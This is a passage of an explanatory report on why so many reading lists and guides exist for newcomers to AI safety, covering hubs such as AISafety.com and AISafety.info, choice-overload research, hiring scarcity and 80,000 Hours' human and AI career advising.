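# Too many reading lists and guides for newcomers to AI safety

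## What does a newcomer to AI safety find, and why are there so many guides?

AI safety is the study of how to reduce the risks that artificial intelligence poses. EA Forum's *AI safety*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, divides the work into technical alignment (research on getting AI systems to follow human or moral goals), governance (such as coordinating regulation between countries) and forecasting what AI systems will be able to do. A newcomer is someone who wants to learn about the field or work in it but is not yet established in it, such as a student choosing courses or a software engineer considering a career change.

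Newcomers find a few kinds of resource online. A curriculum is an ordered course of study, which people take alone or with a group. A reading list is a selection of texts recommended for study, in order or not. A career guide deals with getting work. For example, *AI safety technical research*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, covers the types of research, how hard the jobs are to get and how long people may need to prepare for them. A hub gathers many kinds of resource on one website. The AISafety.com home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, links to events, communities, self-study material, jobs, newsletters, funders, advisers, volunteer projects and a map of the field's organisations. A list of lists is a page whose entries are themselves lists or directories. These categories overlap. The launch post *AISafety.com resources for AI safety* (2024) introduced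 the site as both a hub and a list of lists.

A newcomer can come across most of these in one conversation. In *Asking for AI safety career advice*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, an undergraduate in cognitive science asked for pointers. Replies named a career guide (80,000 Hours), a hub (AISafety.com), a curriculum for technical research (ARENA) and the usual introductory course (AI Safety Fundamentals), though with some doubt about whether the course was still as good as it had been.

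### How the guides piled up

The early public guides came from a handful of organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, had a research guide with reading lists by 2015, which it announced as the replacement for an older course list. 80,000 Hours published *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) in August 2016, directing undergraduates mostly to textbooks on machine learning, statistics, game theory and logic. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley had published a bibliography by about 2017, and the guides began to refer readers to one another. 80,000 Hours added a note to its syllabus recommending CHAI's list as more comprehensive and up to date. The researcher Victoria Krakovna referred readers to both in the Future of Life Institute's *Introductory resources on AI safety research*.

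None of these was a course anyone could enrol in. LessWrong's *Road to AI Safety Excellence*, last updated in January 2018, describes beginners learning each concept from the paper that introduced it, usually with nobody to answer questions. The project of that name, RAISE, tried to fix this with a single online course and its own filmed lectures. It ran for about two years, never found stable funding, and closed in June 2019. Toon Alfrink (2019), in *RAISE post-mortem*, recalls that more than eighty people signed up to volunteer but most did not turn up consistently.

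The course that caught on began in Cambridge, to bring beginners up to the level of a local reading group. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student there, assembled the curriculum from existing papers and posts. The course ran online in the summer of 2021 with 168 participants, and a public version, *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, followed in October.

By 2022 there were enough courses and reading lists that people had started compiling lists of them. Nonlinear, a group that funds and starts AI safety projects, released a spreadsheet of them. "Lots of people have made courses and reading lists to help simplify things," Nonlinear said, and it recommended Ngo's curriculum from among those it had looked at. In October 2022, *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about* (Akash, 2022) also started readers on Ngo's course, then listed programmes, funding and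 exercises. One commenter added six more collections, apparently including Nonlinear's. Another asked to add the post to Stampy, the project behind the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, so that someone would keep it current, and Akash agreed.

Several websites followed, each offering one type of resource: aisafety.training for programmes (announced in January 2023), aisafety.community for groups, aisafety.video for recordings and aisafety.world for a map. In May 2024, AISafety.com brought much the same range of resources onto one site, relying largely on volunteers.

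### What is on offer in 2026

No full count of these resources seems to exist, but partial counts give a sense of the scale. AISafety.com's *Self-study* page had 24 entries in a copy from May 2026, ranging from a 75-minute course by Google DeepMind to a graduate course at Harvard. Seven are marked "introductory". Four come from one organisation, BlueDot Impact, which also ran AI Safety Fundamentals, the later version of Ngo's course. A few entries, such as CHAI's bibliography and Krakovna's collection, are themselves reading lists.

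AISafety.info's list of introductions to AI safety is much longer. The version its editors posted in February 2025 has about 168 entries, nine of them under the heading "Similar lists". One guide for newcomers appears in two sections, with its author's name spelled differently in each.

The broadest of the three counts comes from the EA Forum tag *AI safety resources and materials*, which held about 135 posts by October 2026, 41 of them from that year. Many are not guides (some are funding notices or advice on writing rejection letters), so the number overstates the choice. The 2026 posts do include a beginners' guide in English and Spanish, a comparison of AI policy courses, and a September post asking where people send newcomers. The three counts overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. They also leave out material that local groups keep on their own sites, such as MIT AI Alignment's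 *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group that uses the familiar name but has its own curriculum.

### Four guides side by side

A newcomer to AI safety might start with four well-known guides. Two are the lists from AISafety.com and AISafety.info. The third is a "lots of links" page that Linda Linsefors says she maintains sporadically. The fourth is 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025), which the organisation has since updated.

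| Guide | What comes first | How much there is |
|---|---|---|
| AISafety.com, *Self-study* (May 2026 copy) | The Alignment Forum's curated sequences of posts | 24 curricula and reading lists |
| AISafety.info (February 2025) | "Four Background Claims" by Nate Soares, at the head of six top recommendations | About 168 entries |
| Linsefors (December 2024) | Contact AI Safety Quest, or read only the highlighted links; AI Safety Fundamentals heads the courses | About 17 courses and study guides, plus many other links |
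| 80,000 Hours (2025, since updated) | "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse | 11 readings |

So the newcomer gets four different first steps, though being listed first is not always an endorsement. 80,000 Hours numbers its readings without ranking them. On AISafety.com, the order did mean something at one point. BAISH, an AI safety group in Buenos Aires, reproduced the site's October 2025 self-study text on its *Learning Resources* page, which lists the curated sequences under "Fundamental reading" and BlueDot's alignment and governance courses under "Standard introductory courses".

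Below the top entry, the guides list many of the same courses. *Introduction to ML Safety*, the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the curriculum *Key Phenomena in AI Risk* and Krakovna's collection all appear on AISafety.com, AISafety.info and Linsefors's page. ARENA, a levelled guide to research engineering and CHAI's bibliography each appear on two of the three. Other courses appear on only one, including the Harvard course and a BlueDot course for economists, both on AISafety.com.

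AISafety.info and 80,000 Hours, however, recommend mostly different essays. None of AISafety.info's six top recommendations is among 80,000 Hours' eleven. Three of the eleven do appear further down AISafety.info's long list: *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, *The Most Important Century* by Holden Karnofsky, and Joe Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI. Of the other eight, four came out in March or April 2025, after AISafety.info's editors had posted their version. The editors could have included the remaining four, such as *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. One of AISafety.info's six, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, is an 80,000 Hours article, but 80,000 Hours links it only at the foot of its own list. Soares's essay was already the first core reading in Ngo's 2021 curriculum.

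This mismatch arises partly because the guides have different purposes. 80,000 Hours chose texts that shape the current debate, including some it disagrees with. AISafety.info collects introductions. Its six take about eleven hours to read, more than half of that on a single survey of research problems. Someone who wants to follow the debate about AI could sensibly read different things from someone who wants to start doing research, but newcomers have trouble telling which reader a guide is for. Two of the four guides address readers who already feel lost. Linsefors sends them to AI Safety Quest, whose volunteers give guidance, while 80,000 Hours offers its eleven texts and then links to six more lists by topic.

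### Why the lists multiply

Guides go out of date, and their compilers admit this more readily than any other weakness. AISafety.info's editors warn that some of their entries are over five years old, such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which has little on modern deep learning. Within months of publishing, Akash had to mark one recommended programme as closed and redirect readers from another. The 2016 syllabus now has a notice from April 2024 recommending AI Safety Fundamentals and two resource collections, above an older notice recommending CHAI. The newer advice has aged too, since the May 2026 copy of *Self-study* has four BlueDot courses and none called AI Safety Fundamentals.

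The number of guides grows because outdated ones stay online and other compilers keep linking to them, so new guides add to the total instead of replacing old ones. No compiler gives this explanation, but the dates suggest it. AISafety.com still listed CHAI's bibliography in 2026, years after the bibliography had displaced another reading list.

Guides also take little work to make. In November 2021 Alfrink returned to his account of RAISE and asked why the Cambridge course was succeeding where his had failed. He answered that its organisers used existing materials, which made a course "orders of magnitude easier" to produce. He was writing about a course with people to run it. It is safe to infer that a bare list takes even less work, because several lists were by-products of something else. Nonlinear made its spreadsheet for internal use. MATS, a research training programme, published the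 curriculum of its own discussion groups. Redwood Research had also already used its *AI Futurism Reading List* before publishing it.

Redwood's list also illustrates a difference of opinion about the field. Its compiler describes it as opinionated, weighted towards the topics Redwood works on, and not meant to be comprehensive. AISafety.com lists one guide for people who expect that alignment will need strong theory before it works on superintelligent systems, and another that covers a single mathematical research agenda. A general introduction, however good, will not satisfy authors with views like these. Akash went further and saw a drawback in any popular curriculum, because people who read the same things may come to think the same way.

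Differences in audience may also explain why there are so many guides. There are courses for economists, policy people and working engineers, and the descriptions usually name the intended reader. This explanation is again an inference, but a small one. Format can be another reason. In 2026 Lens Academy, a new course provider, built an introductory course around one book. Its founder, commenting on *Reflections on Lens Academy*, wrote that its other courses still consist of dozens of separate resources.

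The evidence that authors don't know what already exists is much weaker, with only one ambiguous case to support it. Marius Hobbhahn wrote *AI safety starter pack* (2022) because good materials were "often unknown", but he meant unknown to the people trying to enter the field. He knew the materials well enough to list them, and later added links to two newer guides, after which a reader asked whether everyone was now supposed to use one of those instead. The ambiguous case is Tristan Katz's *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*. In September 2025, Katz knew of no single overview of the work being done and how the efforts fit together, so he drew one for newcomers. AISafety.com had announced the second version of its map five months before, but that map shows organisations, programmes and projects. Katz wanted to show the links between kinds of work, so he may have known of the AISafety.com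 map and still found a gap.

Several compilers made their collections because there was already so much material. Nonlinear gave this reason for the spreadsheet, and AISafety.com's makers gave a version of it in 2024, when they wrote that people often had trouble finding the right resources. In *Hiring landscape in AI safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) gave a similar reason for a document on hiring needs, since the information was scattered across two forums, Substack newsletters and personal blogs. Each collection is a reasonable response to this problem, but also adds to what newcomers have to find. The collections now refer to one another in a loop. AISafety.com's home page sends visitors to AISafety.info to learn what AI safety is, and AISafety.info's answer to *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* starts by sending them to AISafety.com.

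## Is the number of guides what holds newcomers back?

In 2023 a clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people about the problems they had when entering AI safety. Most had become interested in it six to eighteen months earlier. Almost all said the field was hard to navigate, especially those from backgrounds unusual for the field, such as psychology or product management. They described many research topics and people to follow, but little that organised these for beginners. The write-up includes no complaints about the number of guides.

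Most of the 14 also had no trouble keeping up with important information, though some found it scattered across LessWrong, personal blogs, Twitter and news sites. They often said that Ngo's introductory course and career advising from 80,000 Hours had helped them. Finding work was a bigger problem. Only two had a financially stable job in the field, although many had applied for numerous positions. Almost half had nobody around them who shared their interest, and nearly half reported some anxiety or depressive symptoms related to AI.

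The psychologist followed a script loosely and chose not to report percentages from such a small sample. Most interviewees belonged to a Slack group about AI alignment, which people tend to find only once they know something about the field, so anyone who got lost at the start was probably not in it. The invitation also said the interviews would be about problems, which may have put off people who had none. "Almost all" therefore means that the complaint is common among people who had made some progress in the field and had problems to report.

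*New talent is coming to AI safety: what happens next?* reports a later and somewhat larger set of interviews, focused on experienced people. The interviewees were 18 professionals trying to move into the field and 7 people who lead organisations or work on hiring. Thirteen people, with 15 years of experience on average, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. Most had put hundreds of hours into applications, courses, fellowships, conferences and mentoring. Their difficulties were largely with hiring. This sample is self-selected too, since most of the career changers came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team.

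### Three different complaints

"There are too many guides" can stand for at least three complaints, and they call for different remedies.

One possible explanation is that a newcomer has several lists open, can't choose between them, and puts off starting. Removing or ranking some of the lists would help this person. There is little evidence that many newcomers are in this position. Nonlinear gave the abundance of courses as a reason for compiling its spreadsheet, but that is its own impression, and the 14 interviewees talked more about the size of the field than the size of its reading lists.

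Other newcomers never find the guides. In a forum exchange about AI Safety Fundamentals, someone who had given career advice mentioned the early reading guides from MIRI, CHAI and 80,000 Hours. The person who replied had not known that CHAI or 80,000 Hours recommended any materials. The adviser took this as a sign that the older guides were not well known enough, and saw the same problem with AI Safety Fundamentals, because most of the people they advised didn't know they could study the curriculum on their own. This is one adviser's recollection, and they gave no count. Still, people can't be overwhelmed by guides they have never heard of. They need someone to tell them about one, and having fewer guides would help them only if it made the remaining ones easier to find.

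The last complaint is that newcomers who know of several guides can't tell which is meant for someone like them. In a forum post explaining why they had been reluctant to work on AI safety, one newcomer asked for a list of careers sorted by how much technical skill each needs. A commenter doubted that anyone could make one yet, because the field had so few established career paths. One of the 14 interviewees was interested in interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models) but didn't know how to do useful research in it. They thought only people at a handful of organisations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were qualified to say.

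Experienced people have this problem as well. Nine of the candidates in *New talent is coming to AI safety* didn't know which signals mattered to employers. One, with a decade in product work, heard that they should show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what to build or whom it would impress. A shorter reading list wouldn't have answered either question. Of the three complaints, both sets of interviews support this one best.

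### Does more choice put people off?

The complaint that there are too many guides depends on choice overload, the hypothesis that more options make people less likely to choose, or less satisfied with what they chose. Researchers have tested this hypothesis many times, though mostly on shoppers.

The best-known evidence is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams, and gave a discount coupon to everyone who approached. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who approached it bought a jam, compared with 30% for the smaller one. In a second experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their satisfaction with their choice at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from 6. In a third, which is closer to studying, participants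 wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

Later researchers had trouble getting the same results. A version of the jam experiment in a German supermarket, with 504 participants, found no harm from the larger display, and attempts with chocolates and jelly beans failed too. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger set was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12, with positive numbers meaning overload), but results varied a great deal between experiments. Published articles were somewhat more likely than unpublished ones to report overload, which may help explain why the idea became so popular.

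An average of zero can hide real effects in opposite directions. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results covering 7,202 participants and identified four things that make overload more likely: a complex set of options, a difficult decision task, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and a wish to spend as little effort as possible. After accounting for these, the paper found a significant overall effect of larger sets.

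Some of the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues collected show how much the effect of a larger set depends on the conditions. Each row below compares that effect in two versions of the same experiment.

| What people chose between | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Pencils | −0.12 (one attribute to compare) | 0.81 (six attributes) |
| MP3 players | −0.28 (four attributes) | 0.54 (nine attributes) |
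| Chocolates | −0.36 (chooser has an ideal in mind) | 0.72 (no ideal in mind) |
| Coffee | 0.09 (chooser knows coffee fairly well) | 0.64 (chooser knows it less well) |

These experiments were small, with 80 or fewer participants for each result, but their results were consistent. A larger set did the most harm to people who didn't know what they wanted or had a lot to compare.

Recent experiments have not settled the matter. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (Yeung, Leung and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the situation of someone looking at self-study material. The researchers offered 652 people 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises and let them decline. The odds of doing an exercise were three to four times as high among people offered 4 or 16 as among those offered only one. The researchers had expected anxious people to do worse with 16, but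 anxious participants tended to be happier with the exercise they chose when they had the largest set. The researchers call this evidence tentative. Comparing several options with one is also a weak test of overload, because a single exercise may simply not appeal. And choosing among 16 short exercises is much less demanding than choosing among 24 courses.

*Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 2,248 people were given £2.50 to keep or donate. Donations rose by about £0.04 when people were shown more charities, and by £0.23 when they could give to several instead of one. People avoided the decision more often only when they saw many charities and could pick just one. However, a large field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba did find overload among shoppers, according to UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine.

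### How far this applies to newcomers

None of these experiments involved AI safety guides, so applying them to newcomers is an inference. Two of the conditions for overload seem to hold. Newcomers are unfamiliar with the field, and many don't yet know whether they want to do research, work on policy or just understand the debate. The guides are also hard to compare, because a newcomer can't judge most of the differences without doing some of the reading first. An economist who finds a course for economists is in a better position, like the people who already had an ideal chocolate in mind.

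Scheibehenne and colleagues add the condition that no option is obviously the best. In 2023 the field had a nearly obvious choice in AI Safety Fundamentals. The 14 interviewees often praised it, but almost all still found the field hard to navigate. This is evidence that the number of guides was not the main cause, at least at that time. By 2026 the leading option was less clear, as the September forum post about where to send newcomers suggests.

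The wish to avoid effort fits less well. Someone who spends hundreds of hours on a career change is not looking for the quickest possible decision, though someone mildly curious after watching a video might be.

The shoppers also saw all their options side by side, whereas newcomers often find guides one at a time, from a friend or a link in a post. The experiments therefore apply better to a single page such as AISafety.com's *Self-study*, which has 24 entries, the same as the number of jams, than to the field as a whole. AISafety.info's list, with about 168 entries, is larger than almost any set of options in the 2010 analysis. The one experiment with a larger set compared 60 wallpapers with 300 and found overload, but it had only 65 participants. Across all the experiments, Scheibehenne and colleagues found no straight-line relationship between the size of the larger set and the harm it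 did.

Choosing a guide is also easier to undo than most of these choices. A newcomer can read from three lists in one evening and drop two of them. Joining an eight-week reading group is more like having to pick a single charity. If overload does affect newcomers, I expect it mainly affects undecided people who face a long, unranked page or are choosing between courses that take weeks.

### Jobs, mentors and places

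Newcomers would compete for a small number of openings even if they had a perfect reading list. The usual way into research is a fellowship, a temporary training programme with a mentor. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, fellowships should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. These graduates will then need supervision from senior researchers, who are scarce, so organisations select people who can already work without much help.

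*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* points out that fellowships are built for people early in their careers. Someone with an established career would have to leave their job and take a large pay cut for a programme that lasts a few months, with no guarantee of work afterwards.

Jobs are competitive as well. One organisation in the interviews with experienced professionals received 670 applications for a single special projects position. Another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. In a 2026 EA Forum post, a coach who had worked with more than 70 aspiring career changers asked organisations to stop advertising a desperate shortage of talent. The coach's clients had believed the advertising, applied, and been left dejected by repeated rejections. People who seek out a coach may well have had more trouble than most,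 so we can't tell from these clients how common this is. But a newcomer describes a similar mixed message in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026). Two career advice calls confirmed that the field needed their skills, but they seldom saw that need reflected on job boards.

A shortage of vacancies is only part of what holds newcomers back, since some positions stay open for months despite hundreds of applications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives anecdotal reports that almost none of the applicants for generalist roles, such as operations and running programmes, meet the employer's expectations. Several fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for. Employers may be too cautious, as some of the experienced professionals thought, or applicants may lack something they could learn.

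Better guides might help a little if applicants lack something they could learn, but much of what employers want is hard to get from reading. The review lists management experience, a network of contacts and an up-to-date sense of who is doing what, and its compiler acquired much of this through a six-month fellowship. According to another short EA Forum post, the difficulty is in demonstrating good qualities to employers, which a reading list doesn't address either.

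Scarcity is therefore a better explanation than the number of guides for why people who have already studied the field fail to find work in it. The psychologist came to a similar view, ranking the surplus of junior people over places and mentors as the most important problem in the interviews. Scarcity explains much less about why some people never get as far as applying, and both obstacles could be real at different stages.

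To tell the explanations apart, someone would need to follow newcomers from their first contact with the field and record where they stop. If quantity is the obstacle, many should stall before starting any course, and a shorter list should get more of them started. A hub could test this by showing a random half of its visitors a short list and the other half the full one, then counting how many in each group start and finish a course. If fit is the obstacle, newcomers who get a recommendation based on their background should get further than those who get a generic short list. If scarcity is the obstacle, either change might help more people finish a course, but adding mentors or fellowship places would do much more to raise the number working in the field a year later.

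Such a study would have to include people who gave up. One of the 14 interviewees knew a couple of talented people who had lost interest because of problems like these and moved to other topics, but the interviews didn't include them.

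## How do the start pages and advice calls work, and what is known of their results?

Newcomers can look for direction on a start page, a web page meant as their first stop, or ask for advice. AISafety.com and AISafety.info run start pages. AI Safety Quest offers navigation calls, in which a volunteer points a newcomer to suitable resources and communities. 80,000 Hours has professional advisers and an AI adviser, a chatbot set up to give career advice. All of these services are free. None of the four organisations seems to have compared people who used its service with similar people who didn't, so the evidence on results consists of ratings, comments and the organisations' own figures.

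### How AISafety.com guides visitors

Søren Elverlin announced the website AISafety.com on 17 May 2024 (Elverlin, 2024, *AISafety.com*). He was paying for it himself. The site took its job listings from 80,000 Hours, its reading guide from AISafety.info, and its communities, events and funders from lists that other volunteers already kept.

The first version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user", according to *New homepage for AI safety resources*, which announced a redesign in 2025. The team wanted the new homepage to direct people to the pages most relevant to them without overwhelming them. It has a block for each kind of resource, and some blocks feature a single suggestion. For instance, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* presents BlueDot Impact's technical and governance courses as the standard introduction under "Learn", so visitors don't have to compare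 all 24 entries on the self-study list, which is also linked.

At the time of the redesign, the site had ten resource pages, one for each kind of resource and one with advice for donors. The team later split the page for events and training into two. It also began listing each programme's entry bar and cost or stipend, as *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* describes. This should help newcomers tell which programmes are meant for people like them.

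In its user research, the team found that many regular users of AISafety.com knew of only one or two of its ten pages, and often found the others useful once shown them. This looks more like a failure to find resources than a surplus of them, though the team gave no numbers and regular users may not resemble first-time visitors. The redesign makes all the pages more prominent in the top navigation, which works against the aim of showing visitors less. Featured suggestions are a reasonable compromise, but the team doesn't seem to have reported whether more visitors now take a next step.

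### Two hundred checks a year

Since outdated guides are a large part of the problem, AISafety.com's team has published a minimum schedule for checking its own pages.

| Page | Scheduled checks | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Events and training | New listings twice a week; dates and deadlines every two weeks | 130 |
| Funders | Whether applications are open every two weeks; full sweep every three months | 30 |
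| Map | Links every month; full sweep every three months | 16 |
| Volunteer projects | Full sweep every three months; request to project owners every six | 6 |
| Donation guide | Links every three months; full review every six | 6 |
| Self-study, communities and advisers | Full sweep every three months | 4 each |

This comes to 200 checks a year, or about four a week. The team may also write to community organisers twice a year. Jobs update automatically from 80,000 Hours' job board. The schedule doesn't cover media channels. A draft of the site's *About us* page lists one full-time and one part-time employee, more than 30 volunteers, and about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the workload looks manageable.

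Almost two thirds of the checks are for events and training, where deadlines pass quickly, and four are for the self-study page. A quarterly sweep can catch dead links and closed courses, but someone still has to decide whether an old reading list is worth keeping.

It is hard to tell whether the team keeps to the schedule. On test copies of the site, *Advisors* is marked as updated on 16 March 2026 and *Funding* on 19 March. The advisers page also marks three services as inactive, another sign that someone is maintaining it. But each new date replaces the previous one, and test copies can lag behind the public site. To find out whether the checks happen on time, someone would have to record the dates on the live pages over a longer period.

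A well-kept page doesn't help if readers assume it is out of date. One reader was about to suggest adding update dates before noticing by accident that the pages already had them. The team then moved the dates up beneath the page titles. Another reader asked for each funder's acceptance rate, because they had met many people, often software engineers, who didn't feel safe changing careers without some idea of their chances. The team wondered whether showing low rates might put people off, but recorded the request.

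### Questions and answers at AISafety.info

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started Stampy, the project behind AISafety.info. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* (2023) announced 280 finished answers, with hundreds more in draft. It asked forum readers to look for mistakes before Miles promoted the site to his much larger audience. A small team of paid editors had spent two three-month fellowships improving the material. Readers can open any answer as a Google document and leave comments. By February 2025 the site had more than 300 articles.

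The team wanted a single resource for everyone from people hearing about AI risk for the first time to people ready to do research, which is difficult to write. One reader pointed out that the opening section would mean almost nothing to someone new to AI, and the team agreed it could use more text and links. Another reader complained that every question they opened added to the clutter on the screen, with no easy way back. The site had about 15,000 unique visitors in the 30 days before the soft launch, according to its funding application on Manifund, though the team didn't think this was much of a guide to the longer term.

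AISafety.info wrote a branching guide to the question "How can I help?" Readers start with one article and keep following the link at the bottom of each page that fits them best, until they reach an article about their situation. The team wrote the guide when AI risk was in the news and advice services, including 80,000 Hours and AI Safety Quest, were getting more requests than they could handle. Any number of people can use a written guide at once, and by following the branches they can do some of the matching that an adviser would do for them.

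The matching works only if readers can recognise themselves in the descriptions. In a test version of the career branch, AISafety.info tells readers that they might suit alignment research if they have a quantitative background, enjoy programming or are good at breaking down problems, which describes a lot of people. It then suggests that they read 80,000 Hours' review of the career, which takes about an hour, and book calls with both AI Safety Quest and 80,000 Hours, even though the guide was written to reduce demand on the advice services.

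AISafety.info also has a chatbot, Stampy. *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that it searches a curated collection of articles and posts for relevant passages, then passes them to a language model, which writes a summary. The summary comes with links to the sources, so users can check whether the model made something up. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* is a LessWrong post about a rival chatbot that tries to persuade people that AI could kill everyone. In the comments in October 2025, a member of the Stampy team wrote that Stampy had improved a lot, but that its answers were too dense for the average person and it still showed little curiosity about users' views. The rival's maker thought that it did badly on very unusual questions. Neither discussed how well Stampy directs newcomers to courses or jobs.

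AISafety.info's future is uncertain. Its undated fundraising appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, opens with "Stampy is about to die." The project had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and had committed only to finishing an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. By May 2026 the appeal had raised $395 of its $40,000 target. The team may have found money elsewhere. If it hasn't, AISafety.com will be sending newcomers to an introduction that nobody has time to update.

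### Calls with volunteers

AI Safety Quest calls its volunteers navigators. In a 2025 recruitment notice, it asked for at least three hours a week over six months, with one to four 30-minute video calls a week. Navigators typically aren't experts in AI safety, but they learn what the field's organisations and programmes offer, and it helps if they have been through a complicated career change themselves. In a call, the navigator discusses which skills to develop, helps the newcomer identify areas to focus on, and suggests concrete next steps. Navigators also try to introduce people to others who share their interests, which could matter as much as the advice does to newcomers who know nobody else in the field.

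A commenter writing on behalf of AI Safety Quest about AISafety.com's redesign said that navigators share this start page more often than any other resource, and that about a third of their calls could be a guided walkthrough of it. The estimate is rough and comes from a friendly comment, but the organisation talks to newcomers regularly. Some callers in that third may never have heard of AISafety.com, in which case better publicity would help. Others may have seen it and still wanted someone to go through it with them. The remaining two thirds presumably needed something a walkthrough couldn't give them, such as an opinion on their own plans.

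AI Safety Quest doesn't seem to have published how many calls its navigators have given, how callers rated them or what callers did next. Its capacity is probably small. In the 2025 notice, it sought two new navigators, who would add two to eight calls a week at the advertised rate. In 2024, AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS, a mentorship programme for young scientists, also announced a mentoring pilot with six meetings over three months.

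Arkose, a non-profit that sought out experienced machine learning professionals, held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. In its published results, 78% said that their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. To answer, they had to guess how quickly they would have moved without the call. They were also much more established than most people who book a navigation call. Arkose has since closed for lack of funding.

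Newcomers may not know that advisers are available to talk to them. Robertson (2025), in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to*, gave this as the reason for adding an advisers page to AISafety.com, and credited a call with 80,000 Hours for his own job at AISafety.com. By March 2026 the page had 19 active entries. Several serve a particular group, such as consultants, people seeking UK government jobs, or mid-career professionals in Germany. This makes it easier to find a good match, but newcomers outside these groups now also have to choose which adviser to ask.

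### Whom 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours gives over a thousand calls a year, but demand has grown much faster than supply. These figures come from its review of 2023 to mid-2025, except for the calls per 100 applications, which are calculated from the published figures.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
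| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

Some people have more than one call, so the ratio isn't exactly an acceptance rate, but most applicants don't get a call. Staffing was the main limit on growth, and the organisation raised its bar for applicants. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, its four advisers aimed to hold about 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026.

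*Talk through what's happening in AI*, the 80,000 Hours application page, says the organisation now concentrates on people who could make a big difference soon, which often means those with at least five years of work experience. It still speaks with some students. Applicants don't need a background in AI or a finished career plan, but they should already know something about 80,000 Hours' ideas. An automated system reviews applications first, using criteria based on more than 20,000 applications that staff reviewed by hand. When the system's confidence that staff would agree is high enough, its decision can stand without a human looking at the application. Applicants hear back in two to three weeks.

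These rules are sensible for an organisation with a handful of advisers and thousands of applicants, but they make a call unlikely for someone who has just heard of AI safety and doesn't know where to start. 80,000 Hours offers those people its AI adviser.

### The AI adviser

80,000 Hours had a test version of the chatbot in late 2025, partly to help people prepare for calls. On 3 September 2026, Addison, Luca and Cheng (2026), in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, invited anyone to use it without applying. It runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable, with added instructions and a career quiz. It can remember users' details, search 80,000 Hours' job board and email people about deadlines. Users can choose to share their details with the team that finds candidates for employers.

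AISafety.info's chatbot draws on a curated collection, while 80,000 Hours' adviser relies mainly on what its model learned about the organisation's ideas in training, with instructions to search when details or recency matter. A model trained on years of forum posts has probably also absorbed plenty of outdated advice, so whether the adviser's answers are current depends largely on how reliably it searches.

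The team has worked hardest on making the adviser honest about people's prospects. It tests the adviser on imagined users who correctly suspect that a job is too much of a stretch for now, and checks that the adviser doesn't give them empty encouragement. Addison has still seen the adviser write poorly calibrated answers, and recommends discussing any conclusions with a friend or mentor.

### What the ratings can show

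Users gave the AI adviser an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 responses. The rating box appears after the chatbot's fourth message and asks how they are finding the experience, so the average covers only people who stayed that long and chose to answer. If an equal number had left earlier and would have given it a 3, the combined average would be 4.5. Addison and colleagues don't report how many people left or ignored the question. Users also can't know at that point whether the advice will turn out well. The rating is decent evidence that people who get into a conversation tend to like it.

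The chatbot's 6.0 is hard to compare with the 6.03 for human calls in 2024, because one question was about the experience so far and the other about usefulness, and the human advisers spoke to people whom 80,000 Hours had selected. The human ratings also stayed near 6 between 2020 and 2024 while the number of calls per application fell by more than half, so they may not be very sensitive to what happens in the calls.

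80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* reports that 95% of the people who received its human advising would recommend it to a friend, and that 76% said they had changed their career plans to something higher impact. The 95% is a good measure of satisfaction if most advisees answered, but the page gives no response rate.

The 76% figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of the changes the calls caused. People who apply for career advice are often about to change their plans anyway, and 80,000 Hours picks those it thinks it can help most. If 60% of similar people would have made such a change without a call, the calls account for 16 percentage points, but if only 20% would have, they account for 56. The published figures don't show which estimate is closer. Advisees also judged for themselves what counted as higher impact, after talking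 to an organisation with strong views on the matter, and a changed plan doesn't necessarily lead to a job.

### Information or help?

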